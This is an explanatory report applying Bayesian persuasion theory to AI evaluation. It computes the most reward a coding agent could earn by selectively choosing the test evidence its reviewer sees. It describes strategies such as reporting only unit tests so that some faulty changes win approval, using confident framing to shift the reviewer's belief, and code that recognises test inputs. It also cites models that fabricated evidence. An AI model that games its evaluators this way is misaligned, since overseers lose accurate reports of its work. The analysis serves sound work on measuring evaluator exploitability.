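# Bayesian persuasion and how much reward a model can gain by choosing what evidence its evaluator sees

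## How choosing the evidence can sway a rational evaluator

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of economic theory about influence through evidence. A sender chooses what evidence will be produced. A receiver sees that evidence, updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, and makes a decision that matters to both of them. The sender cannot pay the receiver, threaten her, or tell her anything false. The theory took its name and present form from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), whose central finding is that the sender can still shift the receiver's decisions in his favour, even when she knows exactly what he is doing.

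### The prosecutor and the judge

"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both initially believe that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers the two errors equally bad, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Before he knows which is true, he designs an investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full outcome.

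If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge's probability of guilt stays at 0.3 and she acquits everyone. If he orders an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts exactly the guilty, who are 30 percent of defendants. He can double the conviction rate to 60 percent, while remaining honest, by choosing a different investigation.

The best investigation for him has two possible results, which Kamenica and Gentzkow label g and i. A guilty defendant always produces g. An innocent one produces i with probability 4/7 and g with probability 3/7. One can picture a forensic test that never misses a culprit but also matches a good many innocent people, ordered in place of a DNA test that would have settled the matter. Bayes' rule gives the judge's belief after each result:

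P(guilty | g) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

P(guilty | i) = (0.3 × 0) / (0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 4/7) = 0 / 0.4 = 0

The denominators are the chances of the two results, 0.6 for g and 0.4 for i. The judge is just willing to convict when the probability of guilt is 0.5, so she convicts whenever she sees g, which is 60 percent of the time.

For example, suppose that 300 of 1,000 defendants are guilty, and all 300 produce g. Of the 700 innocent defendants, 300 also produce g and 400 produce i. The judge convicts the 600 who produce g, half of whom are innocent.

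| Investigation, per 1,000 defendants | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Conviction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Settles every case | 300 | 0 | 30% |
| Best for the prosecutor | 300 | 300 | 60% |

No honest investigation can beat 60 percent here. Any group of defendants whom the judge is willing to convict must be at least half guilty, and there are only 300 guilty people to go round, so she will never convict more than 600. The prosecutor reaches that limit by wasting nothing: no guilty defendant ends up among the acquitted, and the convicted group contains no more guilty people than it needs. (At exactly 0.5 the judge is indifferent, and the theory resolves the tie in the prosecutor's favour. Little hangs on this. Against a judge who acquits on ties he would shave the 3/7 slightly and convict just under 60 percent.)

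### Why the judge is not fooled

The judge knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent, that the prosecutor picked the test to get convictions, and how often the test matches an innocent person. His motive explains why she is looking at this test rather than another. But he chose it when he knew no more about the defendant than she did, so once she knows the test, his motive gives her no further information about guilt. Bayes' rule already accounts for the false matches, so if she discounted the evidence further out of distrust, her estimate of the probability of guilt would be too low.

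Her beliefs are also right on average. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), a review of the field, explains this to mean that when the receiver assigns a certain probability to something, it is true in that share of cases. Among the 600 cases in which the judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.5, half the defendants are guilty, and among the 400 in which she puts it at zero, none are. She convicts 300 innocent people even though her beliefs are calibrated, because she considers an even chance of guilt enough to convict. She decides no more cases correctly than if she had acquitted everybody.

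The judge's belief that the defendant is guilty still averages 0.3 after the investigation, the same as before. The prosecutor gains because her decision switches from acquittal to conviction at 0.5. When the evidence lowers her belief from 0.3 to zero, he loses nothing, since she was going to acquit anyway. When it raises her belief to 0.5, she convicts. If the judge had instead set a sentence in strict proportion to the probability of guilt, and the prosecutor had cared only about the average sentence, he could not have increased it by choosing the evidence.

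### The one limit on what she can come to believe

The *evaluator* is the party who judges the evidence, which in the courtroom example is the judge. Her *prior* is her probability before she sees the evidence (0.3), and her *posterior* is her probability afterwards (zero or 0.5). The *presentation rule* sets how likely each piece of evidence is to appear in each state of the world. In the courtroom, it consists of the four probabilities 1, 0, 3/7 and 4/7. Economists call it a signal, an experiment or an information structure. The rule that always reveals the true state is *full disclosure*.

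Rationality places one constraint on the evaluator's posteriors, which is that their average, weighted by how often each occurs, must equal her prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this *Bayes plausibility*. In the courtroom example, the average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the prior probability of guilt. If the evaluator expected, before opening a report, that reading it would make her more convinced on average, she would already have reason to be more convinced. So if some possible evidence would raise her belief, other possible evidence must lower it. A prosecutor therefore cannot make every report leave the judge surer of guilt unless she misunderstands his presentation rule.

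More surprisingly, averaging to the prior is the only limit on the posteriors. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that for any set of posteriors that meets this condition, some presentation rule produces exactly those posteriors, and their proof shows how to construct the rule. The probability of showing a result in a given state is the intended posterior probability of that state after the result, times the overall probability of the result, divided by the prior probability of the state. For g and an innocent defendant, this gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7, as before.

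The same recipe works for posteriors that don't help the prosecutor. Suppose he wanted to leave the judge at either 0.1 or 0.9. Her beliefs must average 0.3, so she must end up at 0.9 a quarter of the time. The recipe then gives a test that comes up positive for 75 percent of the guilty and about 3.6 percent of the innocent. This investigation is feasible, but its conviction rate is only 25 percent, lower than under full disclosure. Bayes plausibility determines which distributions of beliefs a sender can produce in a rational evaluator, but the best one for him depends on how she acts on those beliefs.

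This makes the sender's best result much easier to compute. We can search over sets of posteriors with the right average instead of every conceivable test, witness and form of words. The next section describes a geometric shortcut for this search, called the concave closure.

### What "without lying" means

The prosecutor persuades without lying in the narrow sense that he cannot change or withhold a result once it exists. In the order of play Kamenica describes, the sender, here the prosecutor, first chooses a presentation rule, and the receiver observes which rule he chose. Chance then determines the state of the world and, according to the rule, the result. The receiver sees the result and acts. The sender can therefore influence the receiver only by choosing in advance which questions to ask.

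American law makes this a fair description of a prosecutor. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a prosecutor who fails to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused violates due process, and he will volunteer unfavourable evidence anyway. A real prosecutor could order a second test after seeing the first result, but this would not help him, because after g he has his conviction, and after i the judge is certain of innocence and no further honest evidence can change that. The theory also doesn't require him to discover the whole truth about a crime, which a real prosecutor can't do. The "state" can be defined as whatever the most thorough investigation open to him would have shown, and the mathematics stays the same.

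A rational evaluator treats hiding a result one already has differently from choosing not to look for one. Brocas and Carrillo (2005) explain in *A Theory of Influence* that refusing to pass on information is itself a signal, but deciding not to look for it signals nothing, because a person who did not look has nothing to conceal. They draw on an earlier result by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. If the evaluator can verify whatever she is shown and knows that the other side holds more, she reads silence as bad news, so concealment gains nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow reach a matching conclusion for their own game. Even if the prosecutor sees the result privately and can withhold what he likes, the outcomes are the same as when he must report everything, provided that anything he does report is verifiable and the judge knows which investigation he ran.

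That proviso matters. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who announces one experiment publicly and can then run others in private, disclosing only the results he likes. If the evaluator is unsure enough how many extra experiments the sender can run, and if the sender would be tempted to pick among their results even after the ideal public experiment, then he does worse in every equilibrium than a sender who could not cherry-pick, at least when the evaluator allows for cherry-picking.

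The theory excludes false statements. The law, too, often treats them separately from statements that only mislead. *Truth and Deception* (2026), which models a sender who bears separate costs for lying and for deceiving, points out that perjury statutes can require a statement to be literally false, while other laws cover statements that mislead by omission or selective emphasis. Misleading someone with true statements is called *paltering*. The prosecutor's conduct resembles paltering but isn't quite the same, because paltering leaves the listener with a false impression and the judge in this example has none.

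The same mathematics covers a sender who already knows the truth and commits to a partly random rule for what to report. One of Kamenica's examples is a school that knows how able each student is and adopts a published, coarse grading policy. A prosecutor in that position could announce "this man is guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. The judge's posteriors and the 60 percent would be exactly as before, but the prosecutor would now have told 300 falsehoods per thousand cases. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which reworks the courtroom example, calls the best report a "calibrated lie". Whether it is a lie depends on the wording, because "the test matched" is true of all 600 people convicted, while "he is guilty" is true of only 300. The equations include only how often each message is sent in each state, so the ban on falsehood is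 a restriction that the analyst adds on what the messages say. Nothing in training enforces it, and Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found that language models rewarded purely for moving a juror's belief fabricated evidence more than four times as often as before.

### Where the theory came from

The mathematics predates the prosecutor example by decades. From 1966 to 1968 the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency retained a group of game theorists that included Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns. One of their concerns, as Kamenica tells it, was that American behaviour in a series of arms talks might reveal the nature of the American arsenal. Aumann and Maschler studied an infinitely repeated game in which only one of the two players knows which of two possible games they are playing. His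 early moves do not affect his long-run average payoff, so he can use them purely as signals to split the other player's belief into any posteriors that average to the prior. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, notes that specialists in repeated games call this result the splitting lemma, which is the same result as Bayes plausibility. She also warns against treating the two theories as one, because Aumann and Maschler's informed player already knows the state and cannot commit to a reporting rule, while the prosecutor chooses his investigation without knowing the state and its results are fully reliable.

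Brocas and Carrillo studied a leader who has no private knowledge and decides, after each piece of public evidence, whether to gather another or stop. For example, a committee chair can call the vote while opinion leans her way, and a newspaper can shape its readers' view of a foreign policy, without falsifying anything, by choosing when to bring its reporters home. Their paper, *Influence through ignorance*, was published in 2007, four years before Kamenica and Gentzkow's article. The main difference is that their leader can only draw more or fewer signals of one fixed kind, while Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender can design any investigation. This wider choice makes the problem easier to solve, because the geometric method applies only when the options are unrestricted. Kamenica gives this as the reason the unrestricted version became the standard one.

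### A trained model in the prosecutor's place

A model trained on an evaluator's rewards, called the *policy*, is in roughly the same position as the prosecutor. Suppose it writes programs and submits each one with a report. The evaluator, a human rater or another model, cannot check everything and approves a program that seems at least as likely to work as not. The policy chooses which tests to run and which logs to quote, and it is rewarded for approval whether or not the program works. If 30 percent of its programs work, the courtroom figures apply here too, and it could in principle win approval for 60 percent without improving its programs or saying anything false. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) explicitly treats an AI as the informed sender and a human user as the receiver. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) raises a related concern about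 training on human ratings, showing in theory that when raters see only part of what happened, the policy that scores best can be one that increases their overestimates of its work. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes such training as the process that shapes a model's text into an optimal persuasive signal, though this is more an interpretation than a demonstration. The courtroom result concerns how much reward is available, and a policy may never find the way of presenting evidence that earns it. Still, for any reward, one can try to calculate how much a policy could earn by choosing the evidence while the quality of its work stays fixed.

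## Setting up an evaluation and computing the largest reward

Suppose a coding agent submits changes to a program, each with a report, and a reviewer reads the report and approves or rejects the change. The agent is the policy and the reviewer is the evaluator. To find the most reward the agent could earn by choosing what goes into its reports, an analyst writes down five things.

1. The states of the world that matter to the verdict. Here there are two: the change is correct, or it is faulty.
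2. The prior probability of each state. A change is correct with probability 0.4. The analyst can estimate this by checking a random sample of past changes thoroughly and ignoring their reports.
3. The verdicts open to the evaluator, and what each is worth to her in each state. The reviewer gains 1 by approving correct work, loses 4 by approving faulty work, and gets 0 by rejecting.
4. The reward for each verdict. The agent earns 1 per approval and nothing for a rejection, whether or not the change works.
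5. What the policy controls. The agent decides which tests to run, which logs appear in the report and how to summarise the results.

The payoffs in step 3 determine how sure the reviewer must be that the change is correct before she approves it. If she thinks it is correct with probability p, her average payoff from approving is p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4. She approves when this is at least zero, which means p is at least 0.8. Her *approval bar* is the lowest probability at which she approves. If approving correct work gains her G and approving faulty work loses her L, the bar is L/(L + G). Only the ratio of L to G matters, so the analyst can use any common unit for the payoffs.

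Step 5 needs the most thought, because the theory lets the policy produce any evidence, including proof of whether a program is correct, and few test suites can provide that. The solution, as in the prosecutor example, is to define the state as the result of the best investigation available. Suppose the best test suite passes 90 percent of correct changes and 10 percent of faulty ones. The two states are then "would pass the suite" and "would fail it". 42 percent of changes would pass, and 86 percent of those are correct. The other 58 percent would fail, and 7 percent of those are correct. The agent's best reward is about 0.45, compared with 0.5 if some test can tell correct changes from faulty ones without error. For simplicity, the calculations below assume the errorless test.

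The agent has to be able to produce evidence that depends on whether its change is correct. It doesn't have to know whether the change is correct, as Bergemann and Morris (2019) stress in *Information Design*. Similarly, a doctor who doesn't know what illness a patient has can still choose a test whose result depends on the illness.

### The reward curve and its concave closure

The *reward curve* gives the policy's expected reward for each posterior the evaluator might hold. For the coding agent, the curve is a single step, with a reward of 0 for posteriors below 0.8 and 1 for posteriors of 0.8 or higher.

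The *concave closure* of the reward curve is the top edge of the region formed by all weighted averages of points on the curve. For example, averaging the point at posterior 0 (reward 0) and the point at posterior 0.8 (reward 1) with equal weights gives a point at posterior 0.4 with height 0.5. The concave closure has the shape of a string pulled tight over the top of the curve. In the example, it runs straight from the origin up to the corner of the step, then stays level.

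| Reviewer's posterior | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward curve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Concave closure | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

The height of the closure at the prior is the *persuasion value*, the highest expected reward that any presentation rule can earn from a rational evaluator who knows the rule. The proof uses two facts from the courtroom example. The posteriors must average to the prior, and for any set of posteriors that does, there is a rule that produces it.

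Any presentation rule leads the reviewer to various posteriors with various probabilities. The agent's expected reward is the average height of the reward curve at those posteriors, weighted by their probabilities. With the same weights, the posteriors average to the prior, 0.4. The point at position 0.4 whose height is the expected reward is therefore a weighted average of points on the curve, so it belongs to the region and can't lie above the top edge. This means no rule earns more than the closure's height at the prior.

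Conversely, every point of the region directly above 0.4 is a weighted average of points on the reward curve whose positions average to 0.4 under the same weights. Some presentation rule produces those positions as posteriors with those weights, so its expected reward is the height of that point. This includes the point on the top edge, so some rule earns the full height. Neither half of the argument depends on the curve being a step, so it also applies to rewards of any other shape.

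For the agent the value is 0.5, and the recipe from the courtroom example recovers the rule that earns it:

P(passing evidence | correct) = 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 1

P(passing evidence | faulty) = 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.6 = 1/6

Out of 1,000 changes, the reviewer sees passing evidence for all 400 correct ones and for 100 of the 600 faulty ones. She approves these 500, of which exactly 80 percent are correct, and rejects the rest. The agent can show passing evidence for one sixth of the faulty changes without randomizing. If the unit tests miss one in six faulty changes, and the slower integration tests would catch them all, then reporting only the unit tests is an optimal rule, and each report is true.

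For a pass-or-fail reward with prior π and bar b, the concave closure rises in a straight line from 0 at the origin to 1 at b. If π is below b, the largest expected reward is the closure's height at π, which is π/b. If π is at least b, the reviewer approves without any evidence, so the largest expected reward is 1.

persuasion value = π/b if π is below b, and 1 otherwise

The agent gets the largest reward by showing passing evidence for all correct work and for a share π(1 − b) / (b(1 − π)) of faulty work. If the reviewer loses 1 by approving a fault, the bar b is 0.5 and the largest reward is 0.8. If she loses 9, the bar is 0.9 and the largest reward is about 0.44. Raising the bar never brings the largest reward below π, because the agent can always show the truth.

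Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender cannot gain more in any other communication game between the same two parties, including games in which the sender can't commit to a rule in advance. If the evaluator is rational and the five inputs are right, the value is therefore an upper bound, however the policy and the evaluator communicate.

### The same problem as a linear programme

An analyst can draw the reward curve for two states and, with some effort, for three. With more than three states, the analyst needs linear programming, the standard method for maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums.

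Although the agent could write endlessly many reports, the analyst need only consider rules with one message per verdict, each recommending a verdict that the reviewer is willing to give. If two different reports would each lead the reviewer to approve, the agent can replace both with a single message, "approve". She would then know only that one of the two had occurred, but since she was willing to approve after either, she still would be, and the agent loses nothing. Bergemann and Morris list the assumptions behind this argument, including a single designer, a single round of communication, and information that takes the reviewer no effort to use. The argument therefore doesn't cover a reviewer who tires of reading or asks follow-up questions.

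Write a for the probability that the agent's rule recommends approval when the change is correct, and f for the same probability when it is faulty. The programme is:

maximise 0.4a + 0.6f

subject to

0.4a − 2.4f ≥ 0

0.4(1 − a) − 2.4(1 − f) ≤ 0

with a and f both between 0 and 1.

The two inequalities in the middle are the *obedience constraints*, which require each recommended verdict to be the evaluator's best choice given that recommendation. The number 2.4 is the prior probability of a fault, 0.6, times the loss of 4. The first constraint therefore requires the reviewer's expected gain from correct changes recommended for approval to be at least as large as her expected loss from faulty ones, and it simplifies to f ≤ a/6. The objective rises with both a and f, so the solution is a = 1 and f = 1/6, with a value of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The constraint on "reject" holds by a wide margin because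 an agent rewarded for approvals has no reason to recommend rejecting correct changes.

*Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) solves a problem of the same form about a bank regulator. The bank is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent, and a depositor who stays gains y (less than 1) if it is solvent and loses 1 if it is insolvent. The regulator wants her to stay, and maximizes the chance of this by reassuring her whenever the bank is solvent and in a share y of the cases when it is insolvent. If y is 0.25, the depositor stays only when she thinks the probability that the bank is solvent is at least 0.8, the same threshold as the reviewer's. She then stays with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, which matches the formula's 0.5/0.8.

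They then give the depositor some information of her own, which adds obedience constraints, because she must now be willing to follow the recommendation whatever her own information shows. In the coding example, suppose the reviewer runs a check that is right 75 percent of the time, with errors unrelated to the agent's evidence. A good result raises her belief that the change is correct to 0.67, and a bad one lowers it to 0.18, both below the approval threshold. If the agent sees her result before it writes the report, it can choose a new rule suited to her updated belief, and its reward still averages 0.5. If it has to write the report without seeing her result, its best reward falls to about 0.43. At that optimum, the passing evidence has to be strong enough to win her approval even when her own check came out badly, so only one in eighteen faulty changes can pass along with the correct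 ones.

A programme for a larger case has one variable for each pair of state and verdict. With ten states and three verdicts (approve, ask for revisions, reject), it has 30 variables and six obedience constraints, and an ordinary computer solves it immediately.

### Proving that no rule does better

The reward from any presentation rule is a lower bound on the most the policy can earn. To find an upper bound, the analyst uses the *dual* problem, which is to choose a multiplier for each constraint in the original problem.

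We can bound the reward by assigning a number to each state, C for a correct change and F for a faulty one. If the weighted average pC + (1 − p)F is at least as high as the reward curve at every posterior p, then 0.4C + 0.6F is an upper bound on the expected reward from any presentation rule. This is because the reward at each posterior is no more than the weighted average there, and since the posteriors average to the prior, the weighted averages have a mean of 0.4C + 0.6F.

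For the coding agent, prices of C = 1.25 and F = 0 give an average price of 1.25p at posterior p. The requirement holds below the bar, where the reward is zero. It also holds at the bar, where the average price is 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, and above the bar, where the average price is higher. The bound is 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5. Some rule achieves this bound, so both that rule and these prices are optimal. Anyone can check this with one line of arithmetic, without trusting the software that found the rule.

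*The Persuasion Duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2019) explains the prices with a story about a producer. Here the producer is the agent, which has a stock of correct and faulty changes and turns mixtures of them into approvals. A wholesaler offers to buy the whole stock at prices high enough that no mixture would earn the agent more than the wholesaler would pay for the changes in it. The dual problem is to find the cheapest such offer. In the example, a correct change is worth 1.25 approvals, because it is approved itself and lets the agent get a quarter of a faulty change approved as well. An extra faulty change is worth nothing, because the agent already has more of them than it can get approved.

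In the drawing, the two prices are the heights at the two ends of a straight line that lies on or above the reward curve. The best prices come from the line that touches the concave closure at the prior. Dworczak and Kolotilin show that such a line always exists when there are finitely many states and each has some chance of occurring, so the lowest bound equals the persuasion value. With infinitely many states, it may not exist unless the problem meets further smoothness conditions.

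The line also shows where a rule wastes reward. An optimal rule produces only posteriors at which the line meets the reward curve, which here are 0 and 0.8. Any report that leaves the reviewer certain that a change is correct wastes some of the agent's reward, because at posterior 1 the line is at 1.25 and the reward is only 1.

The dual variables are useful even when the prior is known only roughly, because their constraints do not involve it. The same pair gives an upper bound of 1.25π for every prior π, so an analyst who knows only that between 35 and 45 percent of changes are correct can report that the agent earns at most about 0.56. Dual variables that are higher than necessary still give a valid but looser bound. In a problem too large to solve exactly, an analyst can often still guess reasonable dual variables and a reasonable rule. The largest possible reward then lies between the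 reward from that rule and the bound from the dual variables.

### How hard the computation gets

The time needed to solve a linear programme grows moderately with the number of states, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of options. If the reviewer has to choose one of 20 candidate patches, and each patch can be of poor, fair or good quality, there are 3^20 states, or about 3.5 billion.

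*Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2015) gives an example in which an adviser does better by revealing some of what he knows than by revealing all or none of it. An investor must pick one of two stocks. Each is independently and with equal probability a bad stock that returns nothing, a moderate one that returns slightly more than 1, or a high one that returns 2. Her adviser wants her to pick a moderate stock, since only those do well in the long run. If he tells her everything, she picks the stock with the higher return, which is moderate a third of the time. If he tells her nothing, she also picks a moderate stock a third of the time. He does better by recommending the moderate stock when there is exactly one and a random stock otherwise. She follows this advice because, when exactly one stock is moderate, the other is equally likely to return nothing or 2, so its average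 return is slightly lower. She then picks a moderate stock five times in nine.

The difficulty of finding the best rule depends on how the options relate to each other. When they are independent and all drawn from the same distribution, Dughmi and Xu give a method whose running time grows polynomially with the number of options and quality grades. They also describe a simpler scheme that marks each option "high" or "low" without looking at the others and earns at least 63 percent of the optimum, as long as no payoff is negative. When the options are independent but come from different distributions, as is more natural for patches written in different ways, computing the optimal value exactly is #P-hard. Roughly, this means it is at least as hard as counting every solution to a difficult puzzle, and computer scientists do not expect a fast method to exist. They do not settle whether a sender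 could follow the optimal rule case by case without computing its value.

They also treat a prior that nobody can write down but from which one can draw examples, as one can draw tasks from a training set. The method mixes the actual case in with many sampled ones, solves the linear programme for that sample, and gives the recommendation that the solution assigns to the actual case. It comes within any chosen margin of the best reward, provided the evaluator will follow recommendations that fall short of her best choice by up to the same margin. For two verdicts and a margin of 0.1 on payoffs scaled to run from −1 to 1, their proof guarantees this result in the worst case with a sample of about 45 million. For a prior as simple as the reviewer's, a few thousand examples would be enough to estimate the 0.4 to within about two percentage points.

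The allowance for slightly disobedient recommendations is unavoidable. Dughmi and Xu prove that no method with a limited number of samples can guarantee both exact obedience and near-optimal reward, even with two states and two verdicts. In the coding example, showing passing evidence for one fault in six is optimal when 40 percent of changes are correct. If the true figure is 39 percent, a reviewer who knows this assigns a probability of only 0.793 that a change with passing evidence is correct. She therefore rejects everything, and the reward drops from 0.5 to zero. The persuasion value falls only from 0.5 to 0.4875, so it is much less sensitive to a small error than the reward from a fixed rule. A cautious agent would show passing evidence for one fault in eight. It would earn 0.475 if 40 percent of its changes were correct, and it would keep the reviewer's approval as long as at least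 a third were.

Real evaluators do not always choose their best action either. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) considers a receiver who may take any action that is nearly as good as her best. The argument for merging reports into recommendations then fails, because a receiver who would approve after either of two reports may not approve after the merged one. Exact solutions can still be computed quickly when there are few states or few actions, but not in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

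This hardness does not arise for an agent that earns a fixed reward per approval, however long the list of states. With two verdicts, the only constraint that matters is that the reviewer's total losses from following the agent's approval recommendations can't exceed her total gains. The agent recommends approval in every state where approval benefits her, then adds harmful states, starting with those where approval harms her least, as far as that limit allows.

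### Simple rules

The optimal rule can be odd. *Explainable Information Design* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a school whose students' averages are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The better of two employers hires students whose expected average, given their grade, is at least 80, which is worth 1 to the school. The other hires those whose expected average is at least 40, which is worth 0.9. The school does best by giving an A to everyone above 77.5 or below 2.5 and a B to the rest, which earns it an average of 0.925 per student. A school would be unlikely to publish such a scheme, and an auditor who found a model reporting this way might not recognise it as a strategy.

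Chen and colleagues ask how much a sender loses by using only rules that divide the scale into consecutive intervals and reveal only which interval a case falls into. They assume that the sender's payoff depends on the receiver's expectation of the state, and they compare rules with the same number of messages. The best interval rule earns at least half of the optimum, and no better guarantee is possible. If all states are equally likely, it earns at least two thirds, though the proof may need 50% more messages. The school loses very little by giving an A for 80 and above and a B to everyone else, which earns 0.92.

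Earlier results show that an analyst who considers only simple rules, which divide quality into intervals, loses nothing when the reward curve is convex, concave, or first convex and then concave. A single approval bar on expected quality is of the last kind, so an agent facing one needs only a cut-off, with passing evidence for everything above a certain quality and failing evidence for the rest. This is the most common case. In other cases where quality has one dimension, simple rules lose at most half of the available reward. With m dimensions, rules that divide the space of qualities into convex regions are guaranteed only 1/(m + 1) of the available reward, which is a quarter for a rubric that scores correctness, security and readability separately. Finding the best interval rule is also NP-hard in general, although a fast method finds one that earns half of the optimum for a broad class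 of payoffs.

### Whether real tasks have a list of states

One objection to the procedure is that it begins with a list of states, which real tasks don't come with. A change to a large program can go wrong in more ways than anyone could list, let alone assign probabilities to. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) similarly complain in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* that the literature's habit of representing information as numbers limits many applications to toy games.

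This objection is partly mistaken. The list needs to separate two states only if some verdict has a different value in each, for either the evaluator or the policy. If every fault lowers the reviewer's payoff by 4, the number of kinds of fault doesn't matter. However detailed a report is, her verdict depends only on how probable it makes it that the change is correct. Those probabilities average 0.4 across reports, so the ceiling is still 0.5.

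Merging faults that cause different losses into one state can make the computed largest reward too low. Suppose 50 percent of all changes have a minor fault, which loses the reviewer 2 if she approves the change, and 10 percent have a severe one, which loses her 14. The average loss from a fault is still 4, so an analyst who lists only "correct" and "faulty" still computes 0.5. But the agent can tell minor faults from severe ones. The correct changes contribute a gain of 0.4, which offsets the loss from minor faults in 20 percent of all changes, so the agent can win approval for 60 percent. Merging states can never make the value too high here, since any rule for the coarse list is also available on the fine one, but a value that is too low is not a valid upper bound. With a pass-or-fail reward, the analyst can avoid this problem by assigning every fault the smallest loss that any fault causes.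 With a loss of 2 throughout, the reviewer approves only if a change is at least two thirds likely to be correct, and the bound is 0.6, which is exact in this case. A bound computed this way is never too low, but if some faults are nearly harmless it rises towards 1 and is of no use.

The analyst needs to know the spread of quality as well as its average, because the average alone can also lead to an overestimate of the largest reward. Suppose that the reviewer approves when expected quality reaches 0.8, and average quality is 0.5. A reward curve drawn against expected quality gives 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, but Kamenica and Gentzkow warn that this method yields only an upper bound. If 90 percent of changes have a quality of 0.5, 5 percent have a quality of 0 and 5 percent have a quality of 1, the agent can win approval for only about 8 percent of changes, because there are too few of quality 1 to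 bring the average of a larger group up to 0.8.

States that the reviewer has never thought of are more troubling, such as one where a change passes because the agent's code recognises the test inputs. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) describes a decision-maker whose picture of the world is coarse because she cannot conceive of some contingencies. If she learns something outside that picture, she cannot use ordinary Bayesian updating, because she never assigned it a probability. The paper proposes an extension that lets her posterior cover possibilities that her prior did not. The persuasion value does not include this extension and assumes that the reviewer knows what a passing test means in every state. If she has overlooked a way for faulty code to pass, the agent may earn more than the computed ceiling.

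A list of states and messages also leaves out wording. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) models framing that can shift the receiver's prior before she sees any evidence. Suppose a confident tone moves the reviewer's prior from 0.4 to 0.5 while the true share of correct changes stays at 0.4. The agent can then show passing evidence for a quarter of its faulty changes. The reviewer believes that a change with passing evidence has a 0.8 probability of being correct, but only 73 percent of the changes she approves are correct. The agent wins approval for 55 percent of its changes instead of 50 percent.

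Both groups use language models to search over text as well as numbers. Dütting and colleagues have a model repeatedly propose and improve wordings, and combine this with an analytical solver that finds the best presentation rule. Li and colleagues express the whole problem, including the obedience constraints, in language. They report that their method reproduces the theory's results in dialogues about recommendation letters, courtrooms and law enforcement. Searches like these can find persuasive reports that no one would come up with from a list of states. However, a strategy found by search gives only a lower bound on the reward a policy could get. Proving an upper bound still requires prices, and therefore a list of states to assign them to.

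## Which forms of reward pay for selective presentation

So far the reviewer could only approve or reject each change, and the coding agent received a reward of 1 per approval. A designer could instead use the reviewer's score out of five as the reward, or her stated probability that the change is correct. This could change how much the agent gains by choosing its evidence, even with the same programs, tests and reviewer, because that gain depends on the shape of the reward curve.

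This section assumes that the evaluator and the policy share a correct prior, which is 0.4 in the examples. The report covers mistaken priors later.

### Four reward curves

The table compares three presentation rules. Silence leaves the evaluator's belief at 0.4. The partial rule, which was best for the coding agent, leaves it at 0 or 0.8 equally often. Full disclosure leaves it at 0 in 60 percent of cases and at 1 in the other 40 percent.

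| Reward at posterior p | Silence | Partial rule | Full disclosure | Best for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | All the same |
| √p | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.40 | Silence |
| p² | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.40 | Full disclosure |
| 1 if p is at least 0.8, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Partial rule |

When the reward is p itself, the proof follows from Bayes plausibility. The evaluator's posteriors average to 0.4 under every rule, so the reward does too. The same argument covers any reward that is linear in p. The agent gains nothing by either hiding or revealing its failures, so if running the slow integration tests has any downside for the agent, it does best to skip them.

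The square root of p is a *concave* curve, which means that a straight line between two of its points never passes above it. Good news that moves the evaluator from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 0.26 to the reward, while bad news that moves her to zero removes 0.63. Silence is best because a concave curve never rises above its tangent. Under any rule, the model's expected reward is therefore at most the average height, over the posteriors, of the tangent drawn at 0.4. Since the tangent is straight and the posteriors average to 0.4, this average is the tangent's height at 0.4, which is √0.4, or 0.63. The model receives exactly this reward if it stays silent.

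The square of p is *convex*, so between any two points on its curve, it never rises above the straight line joining them. The line joining the curve's ends, at posteriors 0 and 1, therefore sets the maximum expected reward. That maximum is the line's height at the prior, and full disclosure achieves it. For the square, the expected reward also equals 0.16 plus the variance of the posteriors, so any evidence that moves the evaluator, in either direction, raises the expected reward. Full disclosure produces the largest possible variance, 0.24.

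The pass-or-fail curve is neither concave nor convex, and its concave closure showed that no disclosure rule earns more than 0.5. If the bar is below 1, partial disclosure is strictly best for every prior between zero and the bar.

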